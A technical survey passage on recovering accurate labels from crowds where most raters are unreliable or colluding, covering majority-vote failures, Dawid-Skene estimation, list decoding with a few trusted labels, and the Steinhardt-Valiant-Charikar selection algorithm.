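# Crowdsourced labeling when most raters are unreliable or adversarial

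## Why a majority vote fails and what a few trusted labels add

Crowdsourced labeling means collecting judgments about a large set of items from many people or AI systems rather than from one expert. The items may be photographs to sort, student essays to grade or restaurant reviews to vet. The person running the project (the data collector) uses a crowd because the set is too big for one person, and for the same reason cannot check most of the answers. The usual safeguard is to give each item to several raters and keep the most common answer. Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, note that this majority vote works well when most raters are correct but makes labels noisier when most are adversarial.

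Most raters can also be wrong without any ill will. Zeng and Shen mention an experiment in which more than 60% of respondents agreed, with high confidence, that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). Incentives can also make most raters wrong. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) note that firms have reason to fake praise for their own products and complaints about their rivals' products on sites like Amazon and Yelp, and that students in online courses might collude when they grade each other.

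Researchers disagree about how unreliable raters are on ordinary paid platforms. Webb and Tangney reported in 2022 that only 2.6% of their participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were valid. *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, a commentary on their article, calls its central claims "radically misleading" and attributes the low figure to how they collected their data. If so, the share of good raters depends heavily on recruitment, and a collector who has just opened a new task does not know that share.

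### The rating table

There are *n* raters and *m* items, and each item has a true label, here yes or no. The answers form a table with one row per rater and one column per item. Most cells are blank because each rater judges only *r* items, far fewer than *m*. If each rater judges 20 of 10,000 items at random, two raters share 0.04 items on average. Comparing raters pair by pair is therefore nearly useless, and any method has to use the pattern of the whole table.

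A fraction α of the raters is reliable, meaning that their answers agree with the truth up to some limited error. The limit varies by paper. Zeng and Shen first assume that reliable raters are never wrong, then allow them to err on any given item with some probability below one half. Steinhardt and colleagues require that each reliable rater's judgments match the collector's own on average, and that reliable raters make errors independently of one another. The remaining raters may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable ones answer. The collector has at best a lower bound on α and does not know which raters are reliable, but can judge a small number *k* of items personally. Those judgments are the trusted labels.

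A majority vote can fail with only five raters. In the table below, each rater has judged all six items. A and B are reliable, while C, D and E agreed on their answers beforehand.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| C, D and E | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
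| Majority vote | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The vote reproduces the colluders' answers and is wrong on four of the six items. Hiring more people from the same pool makes this worse. If 40% of the pool are reliable raters who never err, then on an item the colluders lie about, one random rater is right 40% of the time, a vote among five about 32% of the time, and a vote among 25 about 15%. Giving more weight to raters who agree with their peers, the idea behind Dawid-Skene estimation, does not help either, because C, D and E agree with each other perfectly.

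### Impostors

Without the true labels, even a cleverer statistic could not pick A and B out of the table. Suppose E leaves the conspiracy and answers at random. A and B still agree on every item, as do C and D, and each pair says yes to three items and no to three. The answers alone give a reader no grounds for preferring either pair.

Steinhardt and colleagues turn this into a general argument. If α is at most one half, the adversaries can set up a group of impostors the same size as the reliable group. They pick a random reordering of the items. An impostor asked to rate item 17 then gives the answer a reliable rater would give to, say, item 402, with the same rate of mistakes and severity. Any remaining adversaries answer at random.

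The table could come from either of two possible worlds. In one, the labeling *y* is true, group R is reliable, and group S consists of impostors who follow the reordered labeling *y′*. In the other, *y′* is true, S is reliable, and R are the impostors. The table has the same probability distribution in both worlds, so a method that uses only the table must return the same answer in both. If *y* and *y′* differ on a share *D* of the items, that answer is wrong, on average, on at least a share *D*/2 of the items in one of the two worlds. When half the true labels are yes, a random reordering makes *D* about one half, so no such method can guarantee an error rate below about 25%, even with more computing power or a larger crowd.

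The argument assumes that the collector knows nothing about the items apart from the ratings, and that the impostors know roughly what the truth is and coordinate on a distortion of it. A collector who can look at photograph 17 and see a dog in it already has a trusted label. Bored raters who click at random don't coordinate on a distortion, so the reliable group may stand out even when it is small. But raters who have never met can still agree on a wrong answer if they share a common misconception, as in the Philadelphia example.

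### From one answer to a short list

With α = 0.2, the crowd can contain four impostor groups beside the reliable one, each with its own reordering. In general, a crowd of *n* can contain at most 1/α separate groups of size α*n*. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) makes the same point about estimating an average: an adversary can plant on the order of 1/α convincing clusters of data, and even a statistician who knew the exact distribution of all the data could not tell which cluster was real.

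Groups may overlap, though, because a rater who has judged only a handful of items can fit several candidate labelings at once. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) use a pigeonhole argument to limit the number of candidates. Roughly, if we collect plausible groups of α*n* raters one at a time, and accept a group only if at least half its members are new, each accepted group adds at least α*n*/2 new raters, so the process stops after at most 2/α groups. If the reliable group is not among them, more than half of its members are in accepted groups, so at least one accepted group must contain at least a fraction α/4 of all the reliable raters.

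An overlap that small makes the accepted group's answer roughly right only under a condition called resilience, which means that every sizeable part of a group has nearly the same average as the whole group. Samples from a well-behaved distribution are resilient with high probability, but a group of reliable raters may not be if a tenth of them share a misconception.

The ratings cannot single out the truth, but they can narrow it down to a few possibilities. List-decodable learning means returning a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. The idea dates to 2008, when Balcan, Blum and Vempala borrowed it from coding theory in *A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions*. In coding theory, a decoder that receives a badly garbled message may return several candidate messages. Balcan and colleagues wanted to sort documents into topics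 by similarity. Given texts on baseball, football, theoretical computer science and AI, and a request for three topics, a program could merge the two sports or the two branches of computing, and the similarities do not show which merger the user wants. Balcan and colleagues let the program return both groupings and leave the choice to the user or to a later test.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) applies list decoding to data that is mostly untrustworthy. It defines a problem as list-decodably solvable, for a list length *L* and an error ε, if an efficient algorithm can output at most *L* answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate to within ε. The paper explains that this is possible even when α, the fraction of good data, is small, because bad data that resembles the good data can shift the result only a little, while bad data that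 would shift it a lot looks different enough for an algorithm to split it off as a separate cluster.

They also introduced semi-verified learning, in which the learner receives a large dataset where an unknown share α of the points are honest, plus *k* more points known to come from the honest source. The learner uses these trusted points to make the choice that Balcan and colleagues left to the user.

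Which raters count as "honest" can depend on what the collector wants to know. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) describes a hypothetical market survey that never asked for occupation, and a company that later wants to know the tastes of full-time students. All the other respondents answered sincerely, but for this purpose they count as adversaries. Each demographic group has its own true labeling, and the company can use a few new answers from known students to identify which labeling is theirs.

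### What thirteen labels can do

Meister and Valiant give a simple example in which one trusted label is enough. Every item is true, but the ratings show only that all the items have the same label. The items could therefore be all true or all false, and checking one of them shows which.

Longer lists need more labels, but not many more. Suppose a method has returned five candidate labelings of 10,000 items. One is correct, and each of the other four differs from it on at least 30% of the items. The collector labels 13 items chosen at random and rejects every candidate that disagrees with any of those labels. The correct candidate always passes, while a wrong one passes a single check with probability at most 0.7 and all 13 with probability at most 0.7¹³, just under 1%. The chance that any of the four wrong candidates passes is at most 4 × 0.7¹³, or about 4%.

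The number of labels needed does not depend on the number of items, so a million items would need the same 13 labels as 10,000. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Fifty candidates would take 20 labels for the same 4%, and five thousand would take 33. In general, if every wrong candidate errs on at least a share ε of the items, then ln(*L*/δ)/ε random labels keep the chance of a wrong survivor below δ. Charikar and colleagues describe this conversion from lists to semi-verified learning, in which about log *L* trusted points choose among *L* candidates. For lists of length about 1/α, *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) therefore gives a requirement of roughly log(1/α) trusted points.

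In practice, the guarantee is only that some candidate on the list is close to the truth. A candidate that is wrong on 5% of the items has a 0.95¹³, or 51%, chance of matching all 13 trusted labels, so the strict rule would reject it about half the time. The collector should instead keep the candidate with the fewest disagreements, and should expect to need more labels when the good and bad candidates are close together.

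When and how the collector picks the items to check also matters. Adversaries who know the 13 items in advance can answer those honestly and lie about the rest. In Steinhardt and colleagues' method, the collector rates a random selection of items after all the raters have finished, so the trusted labels don't depend on anything the adversaries did. Projects that reuse the same test questions for months lose this protection once the questions leak.

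Trusted labels are useful for choosing among candidates, so they add little if the table of ratings has not narrowed the candidates down. Suppose each rater judges only one item, half the raters are always right, and the other half are always wrong. Every item then gets equal numbers of yes and no answers, whatever its true label. Meister and Valiant show that this is the simplest case of a general limit, which depends on how many items each rater judges. Below that limit, the table can be pure noise, and checking an item reveals only that item's label.

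A semi-verified method can also be converted into one that produces a list, but the list can be very long. Suppose the method succeeds with *k* trusted points and the collector has none. The collector can draw *k* points from the untrusted data and treat them as trusted. All of them are honest with probability α^*k*, so after about (1/α)^*k* draws there is a fair chance that at least one draw was entirely honest. Running the method once per draw gives a list of that length that probably contains a good answer. For α = 0.2 and *k* = 3 the list has 125 entries, but for *k* = 13 it has more than a billion. If the labels are yes-or-no, the collector can instead fix 13 items and run the method once for each of the 2¹³ = 8,192 ways of labeling them.

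Recent theory has improved how accurate the best entry on a list can be. The standard test problem is to find the center of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points when only a share α of the data comes from it. The error of earlier methods grew as α shrank. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) proves that a list can contain an answer within any chosen distance ε of the center if its length can grow to exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²)), and that no method can do this with a substantially shorter list. About log *L*/ε² trusted points are then enough to pick a good entry from a list of length *L*. The theorem is about Gaussian data and does not carry over to a sparse table of ratings. Even finding the groups in such a table takes a separate method, such as the nuclear-norm algorithm that Steinhardt and colleagues use to fill in the blank cells.

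## Methods that infer reliability from agreement

The standard methods for combining crowd labels use no trusted labels. They estimate each rater's accuracy from how well that rater's answers agree with everyone else's, then give more weight to raters with higher estimated accuracy. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It often beats a majority vote, but it can also return the opposite of the true labels with high confidence.

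### Dawid-Skene estimation

In the simplest model, for yes-or-no labels, each rater has a fixed probability *p* of answering any item correctly, and raters make mistakes independently of one another. The general model replaces *p* with a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each answer for each true category. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues note in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) that estimating these matrices for *n* raters and *K* categories requires at least on the order of *nK*² labels, because the matrices contain about that many probabilities.

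The collector knows neither the accuracies nor the true labels, but either would be easy to estimate from the other. The algorithm therefore alternates between them:

1. Guess a label for every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of their answers that match the current labels.
3. Recompute the labels. An answer from a rater with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by *p*/(1 − *p*).
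4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

A rater who is 90% accurate multiplies the odds of the label they choose by 9, and a rater who is 50% accurate has no effect. A rater who is 20% accurate multiplies the odds by one quarter, so a "yes" from that rater is evidence for "no". After the first round, the labels are probabilities, so matching a label with a probability of 0.56 counts as 0.56 of a match.

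Suppose five raters judge ten items. A and B are always right, while C, D and E are each right on seven. The table shows which answers are correct, information the algorithm does not have.

| | Items 1–2 | Items 3–4 | Items 5–6 | Items 7–9 | Item 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | right | right | right | right | right |
| C | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |
| D | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
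| E | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Majority vote | right | right | right | right | wrong |

The majority vote gets item 10 wrong. A and B match the vote on nine items out of ten, and C, D and E match it on eight, because their shared mistake on item 10 counts as a match. On that item, the label from A and B gets a weight of 9 × 9 = 81, and the label from the other three gets 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The true label now has a probability of 81/145, or 56%. This lowers the estimated accuracy of C, D and E, which raises the probability of the true label further in the next round.

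| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy of A and B | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Estimated accuracy of C, D and E | 80% | 74% | 71% | 70% |
| Probability of the true label on item 10 | 56% | 94% | 96% | 96% |

The example keeps all accuracy estimates between 5% and 95%. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, recommend such limits because an estimate that reaches 0% or 100% stays there.

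### The same example with most raters inverted

Now suppose that A, B, C and D reverse all their answers and E does not. The majority vote is wrong on all ten items. A and B match it every time, C and D match it seven times, and E matches it three times. The algorithm estimates that A and B are 95% accurate and that E, the only honest rater left, is 30% accurate. It ends with all ten labels wrong and gives them probabilities as high as before, 96% for item 10 and over 99% for the rest.

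The algorithm can fail even when the liars are a minority. If only A and B reverse all their answers, and the other three raters answer honestly and are right 70% of the time, the majority vote is wrong on seven items. After a few rounds, the algorithm is wrong on all ten.

The reason is a symmetry in the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed answers. Take an item on which A says yes and C says no, and call their accuracies *a* and *c*. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the probability of seeing these two answers is ½*a*(1 − *c*) + ½(1 − *a*)*c*. Replacing *a* with 1 − *a* and *c* with 1 − *c* makes the two terms swap places and leaves the sum unchanged. The same holds for any number of raters and items. Every explanation of the table therefore has a mirror image that fits equally well, in which every label is reversed and a 90% rater becomes a 10% rater.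 More data cannot separate the two. (The impostors of the previous section go further, since they hide behind a reordering of the items and not just a reversal.)

Gao and Zhou prove that a version of the algorithm with a carefully chosen starting point comes close to either the true labels or their exact reverse, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the number of raters grows. To determine which it has found, they must also assume that the raters' average accuracy is slightly above one half. The example meets this assumption at first, when the average is 82%, but not when four raters invert their answers (26%) or when only A and B do (42%).

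This condition can hold even when most raters guess at random, because their 50% accuracy cannot pull the average below one half. Gao and Zhou construct a crowd of mostly random guessers in which majority voting does not converge on the truth as the crowd grows, but Dawid-Skene converges exponentially fast.

The algorithm can also settle on a poor answer depending on where it starts. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) compute a better starting point by splitting the raters into three groups and comparing the groups' average answers. Their guarantee requires that, on average within each group, the right label is more likely than any particular wrong one, though individual raters may still be worse than chance.

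### Results with a minority of adversaries

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated twelve raters labeling 1,500 items. Five were experts (85–97% accurate), five were mediocre (58–72%) and two were adversarial (35–50%). With three, five or seven votes per item, Dawid-Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. Without the adversaries, the advantage was still 3.0 to 3.5 points, so about half of the full advantage came from distinguishing experts from mediocre raters.

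The simulation also tested a simpler rule from a working system. Each rater starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 0.1 for each agreement with the consensus, up to a maximum of 2, and falls by 0.1 for each disagreement. This rule barely improved on majority voting. Anyone who agrees more often than not drifts up to the maximum, so experts and mediocre raters ended with the same weight. With three votes per item, even the adversaries had a median weight of 1.9.

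These adversaries were mild, since they voted independently and were close to guessing. The whole crowd's average accuracy was about 72%. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) simulated colluders who all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the true answer on the rest. As the share of colluders grew, Dawid-Skene's accuracy fell quickly to about 50%, and majority voting did better until colluders made up half of the crowd. Dawid-Skene assumes that raters make errors independently, so it counts the colluders' agreement as evidence of accuracy.

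Dawid-Skene did better in other simulations from 2026. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports that Dawid-Skene had the lowest error of three methods with up to 40% adversarial raters, while majority voting deteriorated sharply. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) randomized or flipped the labels of up to half the raters. When few raters were corrupted, Dawid-Skene generally did better than item-response models, which also estimate how hard each item is. It generally did worse when many were corrupted. "Adversarial" covers quite different behavior in these experiments, so a method that tolerated a given percentage of adversaries in one of them may not tolerate the same percentage under another kind of attack.

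### Filtering out raters with a bad reputation

Some researchers drop the assumption that every rater follows a probability model. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, assume that most raters are honest, that honest raters make random mistakes, and that the remaining raters may follow any strategy. They look for outlier raters, whose labels the collector can discard before running Dawid-Skene or any other method.

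Their "soft" algorithm penalizes raters on every item that has received both answers. It divides one penalty point equally among the raters who said yes and another among those who said no, then averages each rater's penalties over all the items that rater judged. If four raters say yes and one says no, the dissenter gets a full point and the others get a quarter each. In the five-rater table of the previous section, where three colluders outvote two reliable raters, the reliable raters get half a point each on every disputed item and the colluders get a third each, so the filter would remove the reliable raters.

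An honest majority is not always enough. Against adversaries who answer yes to everything, the required share of honest raters rises with the share of items whose true label is yes, because the adversaries are then right more often. More sophisticated adversaries can defeat the soft algorithm. Against them, Jagabathula and colleagues use a "hard" version, which assigns the full point for each disputed item to one rater on each side and spreads these points as evenly as it can. If a small group of adversaries disputes many items, each member still receives many points.

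They also prove a limit on any method that ignores who the raters are and what the items are. If honest raters never err, *k* adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from *k* honest raters, and for some items no such method can do better than a random guess. The number of such items depends on who rated what. A restaurant with reviews from only four honest customers is vulnerable to four fake accounts, even if the site has thousands of honest users.

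On five real datasets, removing up to ten raters improved the accuracy of six standard methods by 9.8% on average. This suggests that a few raters with odd answering patterns cause much of the error in ordinary paid crowds.

### Robust rank-one matrix completion

Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, infer raters' reliability from how often pairs of raters agree. For yes-or-no items, a rater who is correct with probability *p* has skill *s* = 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for one who guesses at random and −1 for one who is always wrong. If two raters err independently, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their skills. For example, raters with accuracies of 90% and 80% have skills of 0.8 and 0.6. They agree on 74% of items and disagree on 26%, a difference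 of 0.48, which equals 0.8 × 0.6. A table of these differences for all pairs is therefore a multiplication table of the raters' skills, known as a rank-one matrix.

Dividing a rater's entry for one partner by that partner's skill gives an estimate of the rater's own skill. Honest partners give roughly the same estimate, but an adversary can push the estimate to any value. For each rater, the algorithm discards the *F* highest and *F* lowest estimates, where *F* is an upper limit on how many adversaries any one rater shares items with. It then averages the rest and repeats the process with the new skill estimates.

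Whether this works depends on which raters share items. Two raters are linked if they have enough items in common to measure their agreement. Ma and Olshevsky prove that the algorithm recovers the honest raters' entries in the table if and only if the network of links is "2*F* + 1-robust", meaning that for any two separate groups of raters, at least one group contains someone with at least 2*F* + 1 links outside that group. Each rater may discard up to 2*F* estimates, so the extra link guarantees that some information still passes between groups.

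If the collector assigns items at random, the tolerable share of adversaries among *n* raters is roughly 1/(2 log log *n*). This share shrinks very slowly as the crowd grows and is still about 16% with ten billion raters. The method did better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Ma and Olshevsky planted adversaries in 17 real datasets, and their method was the most accurate on 16. On five of the larger datasets, it was the only method that still worked when about half the raters were corrupted.

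The paper warns that random assignment is possible on Mechanical Turk but not on a site like Yelp, where customers choose what to review. When few reviewers rate the same items, the theorem may offer no protection against even a small number of adversaries. The paper suggests that such a site could create more overlap by recommending items for users to rate.

The label-flip symmetry also remains, because reversing the sign of every skill leaves every product unchanged. The algorithm therefore finds only the size of each skill and needs a separate step to assign the signs.

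### Learning whom to trust, ignore or flip

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to judgments about which of two behaviors is better. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, uses these comparisons to learn a reward model, a function *R* that scores behavior and is then used to train another system, such as a simulated robot. It also learns a trust value *t* for each rater. The probability that a rater prefers behavior *x* to behavior *y* rises with *t* × (*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*)). Training should make *t* positive for reliable raters, close to zero for random ones, and negative for those who consistently prefer the worse behavior. A negative *t* reverses a rater's preferences, so the model can still learn from them.

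Reversing the sign of *R* and of every *t* leaves all these probabilities unchanged. If the method learns the reversed answer, the robot does the opposite of what the designers intended. Hosseini and colleagues start with all scores at zero and equal trust in everyone, so the first training step works like an equal vote. The method found the correct direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, but in none with one reliable rater and three adversaries.

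In tests of every mixture of reliable, random and adversarial raters in a crowd of ten, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. Random raters made little difference except when those two groups were nearly equal in size. As with Dawid-Skene, the reliable raters did not have to be a majority of the whole crowd.

Hosseini and colleagues warn that if opposed raters outnumber aligned ones, training "can lock onto the inverted reward branch". They add that a rater with negative trust may simply have different values from the majority, in which case flipping their answers would override a legitimate opinion.

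### When these methods are the better choice

If α is above one half and trusted labels are expensive, inferring reliability from agreement is usually the better choice. For example, a hospital that asks trained staff to label scans can expect most of the staff to do better than chance, while each trusted label might take an hour of a specialist's time. The hospital can also assign scans at random and collect several labels for each. A method that returns a list of candidates would give the specialist more work, even though the staff's agreement already points to a single answer.

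A little outside information makes these methods safer. If the only danger is a complete reversal, one trusted label on an item the algorithm labels with high confidence is usually enough to detect it, as in Meister and Valiant's example. Checking item 7 would have exposed the error in the inverted table. Traganitis and Giannakis similarly use one trusted rater. Their method sorts raters into two groups by their patterns of agreement, then assumes the honest group is either the larger one or the one with a rater known to be honest. The version with a known honest rater was the most accurate method at most of the proportions of adversaries they tested. It assumes that adversaries cannot see the honest raters' answers, so it offers no guarantee against impostors who copy them.

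## Selecting the best items with a few ratings of one's own

When most raters are adversarial, agreement among them can't show whom to trust, so Steinhardt and colleagues have the collector rate a small random sample of the items. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, they prove that combining these few ratings with the crowd's is enough to select a set of items nearly as good as the best one, even when reliable raters are a small minority. Their later paper *Resilience* describes this as the first proof that such estimation is possible with α below one half. The work appeared as a preprint in June 2016 and at a conference that December, with some changes to the algorithm.

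### The goal

Suppose 10,000 students each write an essay and grade some of the others, and a teacher wants to find the best 1,000. Each essay *j* has a quality *q*ⱼ between 0 and 1, which is the rating the teacher would give it on average. Let *m* be the number of essays and β the share to select, here 0.1. The method has to return β*m* essays whose average quality is at most ε below that of the best β*m*.

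If the best 1,000 essays average 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the selection must average at least 0.8. It doesn't have to include any particular essay, and swapping two nearly equal essays barely changes its average. If every essay is either good (1) or bad (0), and at least 1,000 are good, up to 100 of the selected essays may be bad.

### Assumptions about the raters

The collector randomly assigns each item to each rater with probability *r*/*m*, so a rater judges about *r* items. If there are as many raters as items, each item also gets about *r* ratings. If a rater gets more than 2*r* items, or an item gets more than 2*r* raters, the collector removes the excess, because a few overloaded raters or items would add a lot of noise. Random assignment makes a reliable rater's answers a fair sample of their opinions about the whole collection. It also stops adversaries from concentrating on the items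 they want to promote, as they could on a review site.

Reliable raters must make independent errors. Two of them may hold the same opinion of an essay, but the random part of one rating, such as a lapse of attention, must not help predict the random part of another. Students who discuss the essays before grading them break this assumption, and so may AI raters built on the same model. The assumption doesn't apply to adversaries, whose ratings can depend on everything that came before.

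Reliable raters don't have to give the same scores as the collector, but they have to rank the items in roughly the same order. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the average rating that rater *i* would give item *j*. The reliable raters are (*L*, ε₀)-monotonic if, for each of them and for every pair of items with *q*ⱼ ≥ *q*ⱼ′,

*q*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ′ ≤ *L* × (*a*ᵢⱼ − *a*ᵢⱼ′) + ε₀.

*L* measures how much the raters compress differences in quality, and ε₀ is the largest difference they may miss altogether. *L* is 1 for a rater who scores every item 0.1 lower than the collector would, and 2 for one who halves the collector's scores. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of raters who call each item good or bad and are right three times in five. A good item then gets an average rating of 0.6 and a bad one gets 0.4. The difference in quality is 1 and the difference in ratings is 0.2, so *L* = 5 and ε₀ = 0.

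Steinhardt and colleagues consider this condition fairly mild, but it must hold for every pair of items. Suppose a rater's average rating is 0.6 for an essay of quality 0.9 and 0.7 for an essay of quality 0.6. Even with *L* = 1, ε₀ must then be at least 0.4, which weakens the guarantee for the whole collection. The collector could instead count this rater as unreliable, which lowers α. If most raters share a misconception about even a few items, there may be hardly any reliable raters left.

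### The two theorems

Theorem 1 covers the case with as many raters as items, where the reliable raters' average ratings equal the collector's. It guarantees a selection within ε of the best one, with probability 99%, if the numbers of ratings reach these levels, up to constant factors:

- each rater judges *r* = 1/(βα³ε⁴) items;
- the collector judges *k* = log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) items.

Neither number depends on how many items there are.

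Theorem 2 covers monotonic raters, any number of items *m* at least as large as the number of raters *n*, and any failure probability δ. It multiplies the number of ratings needed from each rater by *m*/*n* and by log³(1/δ), and adds δ to the logarithm in the number of ratings the collector must make. The loss in average quality is at most (*L* + 1)ε + ε₀ in the preprint and (2*L* + 1)ε + 2ε₀ in Steinhardt and colleagues' conference version.

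Weak raters must therefore judge many more items. If they are right three times in five, the preprint's bound on the loss is 6ε. To keep the loss at 0.1, the collector has to set ε to 1/60. Since *r* grows with 1/ε⁴, each rater must then judge 6⁴, or 1,296, times as many items as with ε = 0.1.

### Turning ratings into lists of favorites

The algorithm works with each rater's favorites, meaning the top β share of items in that rater's opinion. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate this with six items and β = ½:

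| | Ratings of items 1 to 6 | Favorites |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Lenient reliable rater | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Strict reliable rater | 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Random rater | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Two adversaries | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 6 |

The two reliable raters use the scale differently but have the same favorites. If we write each rater's list of favorites as a row of ones and zeros, all the reliable rows are identical. A block of identical rows has rank one, meaning a single pattern describes it. The colluders' rows also form a rank-one block, so a few patterns describe the whole table.

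Because most cells of the rating table are blank, the algorithm searches for a complete table of favorites, *M*, that fits the available ratings and uses few patterns. Limiting the number of patterns (the rank) directly is computationally hard, so the algorithm limits the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the patterns' strengths (the table's singular values). For a block of ones with *a* rows and *b* columns, the nuclear norm is √(*ab*).

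The algorithm chooses *M* to earn as many points as possible, where each cell earns its entry in *M* times the rating in that cell, and blank cells earn nothing. *M* has to meet three constraints:

- every entry is between 0 and 1;
- every row adds up to at most β*m*;
- the nuclear norm is at most (2/(αε)) × √(αβ*nm*).

With 10,000 raters, 10,000 items, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the reliable raters' block has 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so its nuclear norm is about 1,400. If adversaries form four impostor groups of the same size with separate favorites, the total for all five groups is about 7,100. If all 10,000 raters had unrelated favorites, it would be about 250,000. The limit of about 141,000 easily allows the impostor groups but rules out unrelated favorites for every rater.

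The nuclear-norm limit has no effect when the number of raters, *n*, is at most 4/(αε²), or 2,000 in this example, because the other two constraints already keep the nuclear norm below *n*√(β*m*), which is within the limit. The algorithm then treats each rater separately and has no basis for filling in the blank cells.

### The spammer attack

The limit on row sums prevents an attack by raters who praise too many items. Suppose the collector drops the limit and asks for every item with a quality above one half, instead of the top tenth. Each cell now counts as plus half a point if the rating is 1 and minus half a point if it is 0. Each group of spammers picks a random half of the items and gives those the highest possible ratings and the rest the lowest.

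The table below compares the points that one such group and the reliable raters would earn in the 10,000-by-10,000 example if every rating were available.

| | Reliable group | Spammers, no row limit | Spammers, row limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 2,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Favorites per rater | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Points earned | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 |
| Nuclear norm used | 1,414 | 1,732 | 775 |
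| Points per unit of nuclear norm | 707 | 866 | 387 |

The nuclear norm is capped, so the algorithm favors the groups of raters that add the most to its score per unit of nuclear norm. Without the row limit, a group of 600 spammers outcompetes the 2,000 reliable raters, and the 8,000 adversaries can form 13 such groups. To fit the reliable raters too, the collector would have to raise the nuclear-norm limit by a factor of about 1/β. With the row limit, raters no longer gain influence by praising more items.

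### Using the collector's own ratings

The table *M* has a row of favorites for every rater, including the adversaries. The collector rates *k* random items and scores each row by how much weight it puts on the items the collector rated highly. In the preprint, the algorithm averages the α*n* rows with the highest scores (2,000 in this example). Some of these rows may belong to adversaries, but this does little harm. Since the collector picks the sample only after all the ratings are in, a row that scores well on the sample is probably good on the whole collection.

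The conference version instead draws 2 ln(2/δ)/α rows at random and keeps the one with the highest score. For α = 0.2 and 99% confidence, that is 53 rows. Each random row has at least a 20% chance of belonging to a reliable rater, and at least half of the reliable rows lose no more than twice the average loss. Each draw therefore has at least a 10% chance of being good, and the chance that all 53 are bad is at most 0.9⁵³, or 0.4%. This is a small-scale form of list decoding, with the 53 rows as candidates and a trusted sample used to choose among them. The conference version's guarantee is weaker because it allows twice the average loss.

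Either way, the result gives each item a weight between 0 and 1, and randomized rounding turns these weights into a definite selection. The algorithm lays the items end to end along a line, each with a length equal to its weight. It then picks a random point within the first unit of length and selects the item at that point and at every whole unit after it.

Suppose the weights are 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the collector wants two items. A starting point of 0.35 selects the items at 0.35 and 1.35, the first and the third. A starting point of 0.95 selects the second and the fifth. Each item's chance of selection equals its weight, and the selection never has more than β*m* items. A draw can be unlucky, so the algorithm checks each one against the collector's ratings and draws again if the selection scores much worse than the weights did.

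### Why noise does not ruin the table

The proof has to show that the reliable raters' rows in *M* are accurate, even though the ratings are noisy and the adversaries know how the algorithm works. It deals with noise first, by comparing the real ratings to an ideal version in which each reliable rater's row contains exact averages instead of a few noisy answers, while the adversaries' rows stay the same. If every allowed table *M* scores nearly the same on both versions, then optimizing on the real ratings is almost as good as optimizing on the ideal ones.

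The difference in points is at most the nuclear norm of *M* times the operator norm of the noise, which measures how strongly the noise can line up with any single pattern. A theorem about random matrices by Le and Vershynin bounds this operator norm by a constant times √*r* if no row or column has too many ratings. The collector removes excess assignments to meet this condition.

With as many items as raters, the noise can therefore change the points by at most a constant times √*r* × (2/(αε)) × √(αβ) × *n*. The reliable raters' favorites can earn at most αβ*rn* points, and the proof needs the noise to be below about ε times this maximum. More ratings per rater help because the points grow with *r* and the noise only with √*r*. Solving for *r* gives a constant times 1/(βα³ε⁴), the number in Theorem 1.

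The calculation also shows why the theorem needs so many ratings. Two of the four factors of 1/ε come from the 2/ε in the nuclear-norm limit. If the method worked without that 2/ε, the calculation would give 1/(βα³ε²), which is a hundred times smaller at ε = 0.1. Steinhardt and colleagues don't know whether the 2/ε is necessary or whether their analysis is loose.

### How much damage adversaries can do

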